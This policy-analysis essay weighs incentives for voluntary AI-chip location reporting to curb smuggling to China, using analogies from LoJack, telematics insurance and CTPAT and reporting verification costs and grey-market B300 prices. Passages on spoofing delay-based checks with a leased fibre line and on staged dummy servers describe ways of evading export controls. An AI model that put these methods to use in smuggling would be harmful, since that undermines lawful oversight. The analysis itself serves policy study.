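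LoJack is a small radio transmitter that an installer hides in one of about twenty places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely, and patrol cars with receivers follow the signal. The company began selling it in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) gives a recovery rate of 95%, against roughly 60% for stolen cars in general, and an average loss per theft of $1,000 instead of $4,000.

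LoJack, a device that leads police to a stolen car, can't be seen from the outside, so a thief is as likely to steal a car that has it as one that doesn't. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) examined whether this uncertainty led thieves to steal fewer cars, with or without the device. The study used data from 1981 to 1994 on 57 US cities with more than 250,000 people. Simply comparing cities would have been misleading, because the company selling LoJack went first to places with a lot of theft. Lecture slides on the study, the University of Notre Dame's *Lojack*, give an average of 18 thefts a year per 1,000 residents in the LoJack cities and 12 across the whole sample. Ayres and Levitt therefore used delays in regulatory approval, which had little to do with local crime, to separate the device's effect from the company's choice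 of city.

After LoJack went on sale, the auto theft rate fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, though other things were changing in those cities too. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three units installed in a central city prevented one auto theft a year. Other kinds of crime did not change appreciably.

This happened even though only about 2% of the cars in an area had LoJack five years after it was introduced there. That is enough to catch professional thieves, because they steal so many cars. If 3% of cars have a tracker, a thief who takes 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of taking at least one with a tracker (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), and a thief who takes 100 has a 95% chance. In Los Angeles, police used the signals to break up 53 chop shops, where thieves dismantle cars for parts.

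Buyers of LoJack, a hidden transmitter used to recover stolen cars, pay its full price but receive little of the benefit, which is an externality problem. Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, put the price at a one-time $695 and the benefit to other people at more than $1,300 a year per device. Ayres and Levitt calculated that in high-crime areas an additional unit had brought society as much as 15 times what it cost, while less than 10% of the benefit went to the owner and the owner's insurer.

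Insurers' discounts did not close the gap. According to Clede's *Lo-Jack* (1988), a unit cost $595 when the system was new and earned its buyer 20% off insurance. Discounts in Massachusetts were still similar three decades later. The *Commercial Automobile Insurance Manual* (2019) from CAR, a Massachusetts industry body, sets the reduction at 20% for a recovery system, 25% for one that also alerts the owner when the car moves without permission, and up to 36% in combination with other devices. These percentages apply only to the part of the premium that covers theft. If that part costs a hypothetical $200 a year, the 20% discount saves $40 a year, and the buyer needs about 17 years to recover $695.

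Cook and MacDonald explain why an insurer would not offer much more on its own. A company that insures a tenth of a city's drivers gets about a tenth of the savings when theft falls across the city, and its competitors get the rest. Only nine states required insurers to give any discount for anti-theft devices. Nobody seems to have measured how many extra units sold because of the discounts, but Ayres and Levitt judged the discounts to be well below the level best for society.

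In a later blog post, *Freakonomics of Car Theft*, Ayres (2007) suggested another reason for a bigger discount. He described a night with the New Haven police when a LoJack signal led them to the house of the car owner's cousin. The owner had arranged the theft to claim the insurance, and had bought the car used without knowing that it contained a tracker. Ayres guessed that drivers who choose to install LoJack are less likely to commit this kind of fraud, since someone planning it would not knowingly install a tracker. He said that no one had yet done a study to test this.

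Only the New Haven case resembles chip diversion. In an ordinary car theft, the owner and the police both want the car back. When a reseller sends chips to China, the authorities are looking for the owner, and an owner who must switch on the tracker will leave it off. The New Haven owner was caught because an earlier owner had chosen to install the tracker and it came with the car. Location reporting could work the same way if it stays active through a resale, but not if each new owner chooses whether to report.

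The chop-shop calculation might also apply to AI chips, but only if nobody can tell which servers report their location. A smuggler who moves 1,000 chips in eight-chip servers moves 125 servers. If 2% of all servers carried a hidden tracker, the chance of picking up at least one would be 92%. But a server's administrator can usually see what software it runs, so smugglers could inspect servers before buying them.

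### What happened in Mexico when thieves knew which cars had it

From 2001, Ford's Mexican subsidiary installed LoJack, a tracking device, in some of its cars free of charge and advertised that it did so. The program eventually covered nine models, but only in four states around Mexico City and Guadalajara, so a thief who knew a car's model and state knew whether it had a tracker. The cars cost the same in every state.

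*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) matches every theft reported to Mexican insurers from 1999 to 2004 to sales by state and model. It compares each group of cars with its own past, allowing for the trend in each state. The usual comparison, between states with and without the programme, fails if thieves move from one to the other, because the states without it are then affected too.

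| Cars | Thefts a year before the programme | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ford models with LoJack, in the four states | 247 | 48% fewer (119 thefts) |
| The same models in other states | 42 | 52% more (22 thefts) |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | No clear change |
| Other models in other states | 824 | No clear change |

About 18% of the prevented thefts reappeared elsewhere. Thefts of the same models rose by 156% in states within 320 kilometres of the programme, while the change farther away was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Thieves did not switch to other makes. Gonzalez-Navarro argues that dealers in stolen parts needed parts for particular models, so when a Ford Windstar became risky to steal in one state, thieves stole one in a neighbouring state.

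Marking car parts had a similar effect in the United States. Congress passed a law in 1984 that led carmakers to stamp an identification number on the engine, transmission and main body panels of the models stolen most often, at a cost of $4.92 a car. Cook and MacDonald report that theft then shifted towards older, unmarked cars, by as much as 20% while the marked cars were new. However, they also cite a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention measures, in which crime moved elsewhere about as often as the protection spread to neighbours. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the original reduction.

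Chip smuggling looks more like the Mexican case than the American one. When a Chinese buyer wants a particular Nvidia processor, as the parts dealer wanted a Windstar, the smuggler will look for the same chip from an owner who doesn't report. The displaced share could well be higher than 18%, because a thief had to go to another state and take the same risks there, whereas a smuggler who buys chips openly may only have to order from a different reseller.

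In the Mexican programme, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the recovery service after the free first year, and 60% did. The reduction in thefts of cars with LoJack shrank only slightly, from 51% in their first year on the road to 44% in their second, probably because thieves still could not tell which owners had stopped paying.

Ford executives had hoped the LoJack programme would sell more cars, but Gonzalez-Navarro found that the market share of the models fitted with it did not rise. Ford cancelled the programme in 2006 while cutting costs. A chip maker that pays for location reporting as a selling point could find its customers equally indifferent, since they too would be buying the product for other reasons.

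### Drivers who let their insurer watch them

Car insurance offers the best evidence on what it costs to persuade people to share data. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied the first large American programme in which new customers could plug a device into their car that recorded mileage, speed, hard braking and night driving. Their data came from the insurer and covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. They also used more than 50 million quotes showing what five competitors would have charged the same drivers.

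Drivers who agreed to monitoring received an average discount of 4.6% on the first six months' premium, whatever the device recorded. After monitoring them for up to six months, the insurer turned the recordings into a score and used it to adjust all later premiums. The average adjustment was a discount of about 7%, but some drivers got no discount and a few paid more. Drivers who refused monitoring paid the standard price, as they would have without the programme.

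In the three states that Jin and Vasserman studied most closely, 15.3% of eligible customers completed the monitoring. Of those who plugged in the device, 27% dropped out, nearly all in the first two months, when they could leave without penalty and the insurer was telling them what discount to expect.

Jin and Vasserman's findings help explain why so few drivers agreed to monitoring. From drivers' choices, they estimated that the average customer would need to expect a gain of $93 to make up for the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully and the bother of deciding. The liability cover they studied had an average premium of $380 for six months, so the opt-in discount is worth about $17 and the renewal discount about $27. An average driver who looks a year ahead therefore gains $44, less than half of what is needed. Those who join are mostly people who mind monitoring less than the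 average or expect a better score.

Drivers who completed monitoring were also safer, making 22% fewer claims in the six months after it ended than those who had not completed it. The best-scoring fifth did 60% better than the unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth did 40% worse. Riskier drivers disliked monitoring more, so a given discount attracted fewer of them than the money alone would predict. Adverse selection therefore gave the insurer a safer group of monitored drivers but left it with a riskier unmonitored group.

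Monitoring also changed how people drove. Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers during and after monitoring, with unmonitored drivers as the control, and found that monitored drivers were about 30% safer while the device was in the car. This accounts for 64% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first period, and the rest comes from who chose to join. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, also found that monitored drivers improved, and more so after negative feedback and where money was at stake.

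The insurer never charged drivers extra for refusing monitoring, although theory suggests it should have, since refusal was a sign of higher risk. Regulators disliked price rises, but Jin and Vasserman's model suggests that the insurer would have gained little from doing so anyway. So many careful drivers refused for privacy reasons that the unmonitored group was not risky enough to justify a large surcharge, and customers facing one could have switched to a competitor. The unravelling that Milgrom described therefore stopped almost immediately.

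Rewards therefore had to come as discounts, and the insurer could afford them only because it kept the data to itself. If it knew that a customer was 30% safer than expected, it could keep that customer with a discount of less than 30%. In the model, monitoring raised the insurer's annual profit by $7.90 per driver and cost competitors $6.20. If regulators had forced the insurer to share the scores with competitors, it would have offered smaller discounts and fewer drivers would have taken part.

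Several of these findings apply to chips. A supplier with exclusive access to its customers' location reports can profit from them, for instance by deciding whom to serve first, so it has a reason to pay for them. It has less reason if it must share them all with a government or other suppliers. Penalties for refusing tracking work only if customers have no other supplier, a condition that a dominant chip maker may be able to create but a car insurer cannot. The drivers who left during the grace period also point to a risk for chip reporting. If owners can quietly leave a scheme, they may do so when they move their chips, so the scheme would need to treat a chip that stops reporting differently from one that never started.

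The 30% improvement probably transfers less well to chip resellers. Drivers can easily make their braking a little gentler, but a reseller either diverts a shipment or does not, and the profit from diverting one shipment can exceed any discount.

Larger discounts are now common. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* reports offers of up to 30 or 40% for drivers the insurer judges safe, and nothing for those it judges risky. Yet Hill (2024) wrote in the *New York Times* that after two decades of such schemes, privacy-minded drivers were still reluctant to sign up, and insurers had begun to get driving data from carmakers and phone apps instead.

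### Trusted traders at the US border

Governments can reward disclosure with easier treatment instead of money. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has done this since shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, through the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT). Importers, carriers, brokers and foreign manufacturers agree to meet security standards and let officials check that they do. In return, CBP promises fewer inspections, faster border crossings and priority when trade resumes after a disruption.

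The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that members accounted for more than 51% of the cargo imported into the United States in fiscal 2023, by value (GAO, 2026). Its figures imply about 12,000 members of all kinds, a small fraction of the firms involved in bringing goods into the country. The *participation rate*, the share of those eligible that take part, can therefore differ greatly depending on whether one counts firms or goods. Large importers ship often enough to spread the cost of security reviews, while a firm that imports two containers a year has little to gain.

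CBP had compiled data since 2012 on how often it examined or held shipments and how long it took to process them, for both members and non-members. When GAO tried to compare the two groups for its 2017 audit, programme officials questioned the data's accuracy. GAO concluded that CBP could not determine how far members were consistently receiving the benefits it had publicised. Global Trade quotes the auditors as saying that CBP had probably relied on questionable data for years.

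About half of American imports, by value, enter under a scheme whose main benefit nobody has reliably measured. Members surveyed in about 2021 still thought the benefits outweighed the costs, and most stayed in. They may be right, since a firm can see its own delays even if CBP cannot produce an average. They may also stay because their customers expect it or because leaving might attract attention.

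The value of membership also depends on how often inspectors stop non-members. In a hypothetical case where CBP examines 4% of ordinary shipments, membership halves that rate, and an examination costs the importer $1,000, membership saves an average of $20 a shipment. A promise of fewer checks is therefore worth little where checks are rare. Applicants for AI chip export licences, by contrast, may wait months, and a faster route would be worth a great deal to a company with an empty data centre.

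There is even less evidence on security. GAO found in 2026 that 480 members, about 4%, had been involved in at least one security incident, such as a shipment with hidden drugs, in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The 4% alone does not show whether members are safer than other traders, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CTPAT Enforcement Needs Improvement, Report Finds* notes that GAO also asked CBP for controls to make its incident data complete. CBP suspended or removed some of the members involved but had no clear written criteria for deciding which. It had not published a strategic plan for the programme since 2004.

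GAO's *Cargo Security* had found in 2005 that importers were getting reduced scrutiny with limited assurance that their security had improved. Any licence exemption for chip owners who report carries the same risk. Officials who trust the reports will look less closely at the people who send them, which benefits smugglers who can join the scheme or hide goods in a member's shipment. Delay-based location verification would help because it tests the reported location directly, without relying on officials' confidence in the company.

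### A pledge without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. From 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours. Members assessed their own progress, and the association did not publish individual results or expel firms for falling short.

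King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care program reduced pollution. They used the U.S. government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which large plants must report by law, to calculate how much each chemical plant emitted relative to plants of similar size in the same line of business. From 1987 to 1996, members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. Member firms also tended to pollute more for their size and sector than non-members.

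Risky firms joined Responsible Care. A company with a bad record had the most to gain from a respectable label, and since nobody checked, it could get one with little effort. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes and found that dirtier firms tended to join all of them except a forestry programme whose association was willing to expel members.

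Later studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, found worse results for pollution and better results for accidents. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for differences between members and non-members. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. Their companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that participation cut accidents by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants.

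Both results can be explained by who bears the damage. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company wants to follow shared advice on preventing one, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. The same division would apply to a reporting pledge among chip owners. It would probably produce better inventories and early warning of faults, which benefit owners directly, but much less candour about resales.

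Responsible Care is a closer match for AI models than for chips. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of the chemical programme only because a separate law forced plants to report their emissions to the toxic release inventory. If AI companies pledged to attach provenance records to their models, outsiders would have no equivalent data to check those records against. The chemical association moved to outside audits in the 2000s, and a model publisher who wanted its records believed would presumably need something similar.

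### A premium for proven origin

Some goods sell for more when the seller can prove where they came from. The European Union protects about three thousand names of foods, wines and spirits, such as Champagne and Parmigiano Reggiano. Only producers in the named region who follow a written specification may use the name, and inspectors check them. A study by the consultancy AND International for the European Commission compared 2017 sales of protected products with sales of similar products without a protected name. On average, the protected products sold for 2.07 times as much. The ratio was 2.85 for wine and 1.5 for foods and other farm products.

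The people who ate the cheese or drank the wine ultimately paid this premium, mostly for the product itself rather than for proof. Parmigiano Reggiano takes longer to make than ordinary hard cheese and tastes different, and the label protects the premium for that difference from imitators who would undercut the price. For an AI model, the counterpart would be a record proving that a product derives from a well-regarded base model, which customers might pay for because they expect it to perform better. Proof of a chip's location would protect much less value of this kind, since a chip works equally well anywhere.

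Minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo are a better comparison for goods that work equally well wherever they come from. Armed groups there were funded partly by tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. In 2010 the US Congress required listed companies to investigate and report whether their products contained these minerals from the region, and industry schemes began to tag sacks of ore at the mine. The Enough Project, a campaign group, reported in 2014 that ore outside these schemes sold for 30 to 60% less. Sellers without tags received less for the same metal, including honest miners in places that no tagging scheme had reached.

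That discount is much larger than the 4.6% and 7% discounts that drivers received in Jin and Vasserman's study, and it arose differently, because manufacturers who had to answer for their supply chains refused untagged ore or paid less for it. Tagging was voluntary for miners in the sense that no American law applied to them, but a mandate further down the supply chain gave buyers a reason to care about the tags.

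### Which rewards brought people in

| Scheme | Reward | Who took part | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack, United States | Quicker recovery; in some states 20–25% off theft cover | About 2% of cars after five years | Nearly everyone; Ayres suspected that would-be fraudsters were among them |
| LoJack, Mexico | Free for a year, then about $100 a year | Every new Ford of the chosen models in four states, then 60% | Owners in other states, where some of the theft went |
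| Monitored driving | 4.6% off at once, about 7% on average later | 15.3% of eligible customers | Riskier drivers, and many safe ones who disliked monitoring |
| CTPAT | Fewer inspections and faster processing | Over 51% of imports by value | Most traders by number |
| Responsible Care | Membership of the main trade association and its good name | All the association's members | Firms that were on average cleaner |

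The biggest difference in uptake came from who made the decision. When American car buyers had to choose LoJack and pay for it themselves, only 2% did. When Ford installed it in certain models, every buyer of those models had it, and 60% kept paying once they were billed. The countries and the publicity also differed, so who decided may not explain the whole gap, but no cash discount in these studies had nearly as large an effect. Discounts of 5 to 20% brought in small minorities. Easier access to a border, or to a market where buyers would otherwise pay far less, seems to have moved larger volumes of trade.

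Risky participants tended to stay out of voluntary schemes that checked them and to join schemes that didn't. Bad drivers avoided a device that would have exposed their driving, while chemical firms that polluted more joined a scheme that would not have exposed them. Checking therefore makes a certificate meaningful, but it also drives away the participants a regulator would most like to see. The regulator can treat their absence as a sign of risk only if few others stay out.

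Suppose 20 of 1,000 chip owners divert chips and never report. If 15.3% of the honest owners report, the share the car insurer achieved, 850 owners have not reported, and an inspector visiting them finds one diverter in every 42 or 43 visits. If 95% of the honest owners report, only 69 owners have not reported, and the inspector finds one in every three or four visits.

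## Prices: what location reporting costs and what concealment pays

Two of the terms in the condition for reporting, B + D + A > C + L + M, have rough market prices. C, the running cost, is a few dollars per chip per year if enough chips take part. M, the value of staying free to move the chips, depends on the *grey-market premium*, which is how much more a restricted chip costs in a banned market than elsewhere. In April 2026 that premium was about $56,000 per chip for one of Nvidia's most powerful processors.

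### Where the cost estimates come from

Avellar and Grunewald, citing the 2024 IAPS paper, put the cost of delay-based location verification at under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. They call this low compared with the profits of the big chip makers.

In the 2024 paper, IAPS expected the whole system, including servers, to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The range of $2.5 million to $12.5 million does not appear there. A footnote gives the only breakdown, with figures that IAPS calls "extremely tentative": $1,500 to $3,000 to install each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. IAPS also assumed that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough.

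Fifty servers at those rates would cost $375,000 to $1.1 million over three years. That roughly matches the IAPS total, though the upper end leaves no money for writing the firmware. A budget of $2.5 million a year would pay for 385 to 1,250 servers, and $12.5 million would pay for at least 1,900. Avellar and Grunewald do not give a server count, so their range may be based on a much denser network or much more expensive servers.

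A denser network would make sense if the aim were to find a chip's approximate position, not just to show that it is outside China. An unsigned technical note that builds on the IAPS paper cites experiments that located computers to within about 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. It suggests renting landmarks from cloud providers to save money.

The number of servers also depends on how fast the system assumes a signal can travel. In an IAPS example based on real network timings, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out Shanghai, about 1,360 kilometres away. But a smuggler might use a faster route than ordinary fibre, such as a laser link. To guard against that, the system would have to assume the speed of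 light in a vacuum, which is about 50 percent faster and raises the limit to 1,400 kilometres. An honest owner in Tokyo could then no longer show that the chip is outside Shanghai.

IAPS guessed from some trials that honest chips might fail more than half the time under the stricter assumption. The operator can add a landmark in Tokyo or pay people to investigate the failures. Neither estimate covers those people's wages or the owners' own time. Most data centres block unsolicited messages from outside, so an owner who wants to take part usually has to reconfigure its network.

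These omissions could double or triple the bill, but it would still not be large by government standards. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, and $12.5 million is less than 3% of that.

### Timing signals against sending inspectors

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published a fuller comparison of methods. *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, described the method to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* He and his co-authors simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and for each one modelled the cost of each approach and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted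 chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario.

A result that holds in every scenario probably reflects the basic cost structure. A network of landmarks costs almost the same whether it checks 100,000 chips or a million, while each inspection covers one building. But a slow or missing reply is only a reason to investigate, so CSET recommends supplementing location verification with inspections. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

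CSET tested physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation for security, accuracy, repeatability and whether an outsider could verify the result. Only physical inspections and geolocation by timed signals passed. CSET did not test the periodic written confirmations that the Chip Security Act would accept from trusted companies. Those are presumably the cheapest option, since they require only a stocktake and a signature, but they give BIS nothing to test.

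Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections of randomly chosen chips as highly effective, but CSET found that they fall short on security. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners is small because data centres already swap out broken chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. The owner would have a day or two to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office, too little time to retrieve it from another country. Avellar and Grunewald partly agree with CSET, since an owner could move a serial number to another chip or send a replica, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff to catch this.

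The June text of the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee, 2026) requires an analysis of what the mechanisms would cost. It also directs officials to develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt them.

### The price of a B300 server in China

The best-documented prices are for Nvidia's B300, which began shipping in September 2025 and which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. Companies usually buy it in servers of eight. In April 2026 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report in which four anonymous industry sources described the Chinese market. The table converts the prices they gave at seven yuan to the dollar, as Reuters did.

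| | Price in China | Price in the United States | Gap per server | Gap per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $571,000) | About $500,000 | About $71,000 | About $9,000 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | About $550,000 | About $450,000 | About $56,000 |

The Chinese price rose by 75%, but the premium grew about sixfold, from 14% of the US price to 82%. The late 2025 premium is less certain than the April one because it is a small difference between two large, approximate numbers. If the Chinese price in late 2025 was 5% lower, the premium would shrink by 40%. The same error in April would change that month's premium by only about a tenth.

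Reuters' sources gave two reasons for the rise. Grey-market supply dried up after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March, and demand was growing fast. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese AI models' share of worldwide use had risen from 5% to 32% in a year. The US price rose by a tenth over the same months, so some of the increase in China was unrelated to smuggling.

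By November, some vendors' quotes implied a gap of up to about $300,000 a chip. These quotes are much weaker evidence than the April prices because nobody could authenticate the hardware on offer. A quote is also only an asking price, and the seller may not have a server.

Some B300s seem to have reached China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that in October the security firm Lava found 32 of them, at addresses that appeared to be in China, through monitoring software their operators had left open to the internet. Lava cautioned that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that the finding did not establish any violation.

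Recorded purchases would be better evidence than quoted prices, but they are few and hard to compare. C4ADS, an American non-profit that tracks illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips that Chinese institutions bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* in Tom's Hardware. That averages about $30,000 a chip, less than half the price of a B300 in China at the time. The purchases included different models, so this average does not contradict the figures from Reuters' sources.

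### Why the gap is not all profit

The $450,000 gap on an April server is a gross figure, and several people share it because the chips usually change hands more than once on the way. A reseller has to set up companies to place the orders, relabel the goods, ship them through another country and find a buyer. Some smugglers also pay to fool inspectors; prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants staged dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. The buyer also goes without service and support, which Nvidia does not provide for diverted machines.

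The largest cost may be the risk of losing the goods. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for $550,000, spends an assumed $100,000 on handling it, and sells it for $1 million if it arrives. The smuggler breaks even when 35% of shipments are lost. Without handling costs, the break-even loss rate is 45%. At the late 2025 prices, it would have been only 12.5%. These figures exclude fines and prison sentences.

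People smuggled chips even at a thin margin because the volumes were large. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up there use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. Erich Grunewald told the AI policy publication Transformer, for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. A shipment of 10,000 B300s would have grossed about $90 million at the late 2025 gap and about $560 million at the April gap.

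Evading a location check is cheap by comparison. IAPS estimated that leasing a private optical fibre for the roughly 100 kilometres between Kaliningrad, Russia, and Gdansk, Poland, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Such a line carries signals faster than the public internet, which makes a chip look closer to a landmark than it is. At the top price, the line would cost $1.4 million a year, or $140 a chip for a cluster of 10,000. Distance is a harder constraint than price. IAPS thinks spoofing works reliably only when the chip is within a few hundred kilometres of where it is supposed to be, so a smuggler in Shanghai would gain little from chips registered in Canada.

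While reporting is voluntary, a smuggler can avoid even that expense by not taking part.

### The comparison per chip

Most of the cost of a verification system is fixed, so the cost per chip depends on how many chips it covers. The table uses Avellar and Grunewald's figures, with $1 million for the firmware and both the low and high estimates for the servers.

| Chips taking part | First-year cost per chip | Each year after that |
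|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $3.50 to $13.50 | $2.50 to $12.50 |
| 100,000 | $35 to $135 | $25 to $125 |
| 10,000 | $350 to $1,350 | $250 to $1,250 |

A B300 costs about $68,750 in the United States, based on a price of $550,000 for an eight-chip server. If a million chips took part, the highest estimate of the reporting cost per chip would be about 0.02% of that price. The April premium was more than 4,000 times that cost. If only 10,000 chips took part, the premium would still be more than 40 times the cost per chip.

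Rewards in other markets also look small beside the premium. The 4.6% discount that car insurers gave new customers for accepting monitoring would be worth about $3,200 on a B300, and the 20% that Massachusetts insurers take off theft cover for a LoJack would be worth about $13,800. Nvidia would have to sell the chip at 82% off to match the April gap, and give it away and pay the owner another $230,000 to match the November quotes.

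Because the supplier has to offer everyone the same terms, an 82% discount would also go mostly to buyers who would not have diverted their chips. Nvidia says that the diversion found in recent court cases amounts to less than half of one percent. If one chip in 200 would otherwise go to China, the supplier would pay $11.25 million, or 200 discounts of $56,250, to keep that chip out. Court cases cover only part of the diversion, so the true share is probably higher. Even at one chip in ten, each chip kept out of China would cost $562,500, eight times its price.

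In late 2025, by contrast, the $9,000 price gap was about 14% of the US price. After smuggling costs, a discount of perhaps 5 to 10% might have been worth more to some smugglers than shipping the chip. The discount would still have been a poor use of money, for the same reason. The supplier would also have to pay it in instalments, each after the chip responded to another location check, because otherwise a smuggler could take the discount and then ship the chip anyway.

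Honest owners need much less. A 1% discount on a B300 is worth about $690. For a cloud company that never meant to move its chips, M is close to zero, so the discount only has to cover the work of configuring the network and any loss from revealing its sites. Nobody seems to have measured that loss. A cloud company with a secretive customer might want far more than $690, while one that already publishes its data-centre locations might ask for nothing.

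A 1% discount on a million B300s would cost the seller about $690 million, some 50 times the highest estimate of the verification system's first-year cost. A supplier will therefore look for a cheaper reward. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply, so Nvidia can reward buyers by moving their orders up the queue. This costs Nvidia little, and getting the chips a few months earlier may be worth more to a buyer than 1% of the price.

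### Why tighter enforcement raises the premium

The sources who spoke to Reuters tied the April jump to a crackdown, and the arithmetic of smuggling shows why a crackdown would have that effect. A smuggler has to recover the cost of lost shipments from those that arrive. If a server costs $550,000 and handling costs an assumed $50,000, the break-even price in China is

$600,000 ÷ (1 − the share of shipments lost).

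The price must be at least $667,000 if 10% of shipments are lost, $800,000 if 25% are lost, and $1 million if 40% are lost. Losses in April may have been below 40%, since buyers competing for scarce servers would also have pushed the price up. That competition gets stronger as some smugglers give up and fewer servers arrive.

The higher price only makes up for the losses of a smuggler who faces the average risk, but smugglers with a below-average risk gain. A cloud company with a good reputation, whose shipments officials rarely examine, might lose only 10% of them. When everyone's risk was 10%, it would have earned nothing by diverting a server. If the average risk rises to 40% while the company's stays at 10%, it can expect to make $300,000 a server (90% of $1 million, less $600,000), or $37,500 a chip. The crackdown has raised its M from zero to more than half the price of the chip, so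 a 1% discount for reporting no longer looks attractive.

Voluntary reporting also makes smugglers bid more for the chips that do not report, so a scheme that signs up 60% of owners gives the other 40% a stronger temptation to sell to smugglers. If a supplier can identify the owners who would be most useful to smugglers, this is a reason to sign them up before those who are easiest to persuade.

Higher prices also put the servers out of reach for some buyers, so they do not mean that enforcement is failing. Reuters' sources said that some Chinese companies had turned to renting, at up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server on a one-year contract. At that rent, a server bought for 7 million yuan takes about 37 months to pay for itself, which is a long time when Nvidia releases better chips every year or so. The option to rent therefore limits what buyers will pay to own a server.

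The premium's future size depends on those alternatives. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that Chinese companies rent two-fifths of their AI computing power. The November rule on remote access restricts such renting and tightens controls on exports along several of the main smuggling routes, so it should raise the premium.

Legal sales of Nvidia's older H200 to China could lower the premium on smuggled B300s, even if American investigators caught no more smugglers. Washington now allows H200 sales to China case by case, with a 25% tariff, and in April Reuters reported that uncertainty about those sales was adding to the price of the B300. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that by late November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing decided whether to let them in. If Beijing approved them, some companies now bidding for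 smuggled B300s would have a legal substitute.

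## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, from optional tool to condition of supply

In November 2026 Nvidia began offering cloud companies preferred supply, which costs it less than a discount, in return for reporting where their chips are. They report through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia announced as optional in December 2025. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips. No other scheme is known to collect such reports from other companies' AI chips on that scale.

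| Date | What Nvidia did | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Announced an opt-in monitoring service | Use of the service |
| May 2026 | Released it free of charge | Use of the service |
| November 6, 2026 (Bloomberg's report) | Required it of Southeast Asian companies that want to become Nvidia Cloud Partners | Partner status and the preferred access to chips that comes with it |
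| November 30, 2026 | Required it of neoclouds outside the United States | Nvidia has not said; presumably future chips |

### A maintenance tool that could also locate chips

Reuters first reported in December 2025, in a story carried by The Standard, that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was running in, and had been showing it privately for some months. An Nvidia official said the software would time messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers, a form of delay-based location verification. It would locate a chip about as accurately as other internet services do, and customers could choose whether to install it.

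Nvidia's announcement was mostly about power use, overheating and failing parts. Operators would be able to see their machines grouped by site, but Nvidia did not mention smuggling. It called the service opt-in and said that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia had reason to present the product this way, because American politicians were asking for tracking while China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned the company about backdoors. A maintenance tool that customers chose to install partly satisfied the politicians and gave the regulator less to object to.

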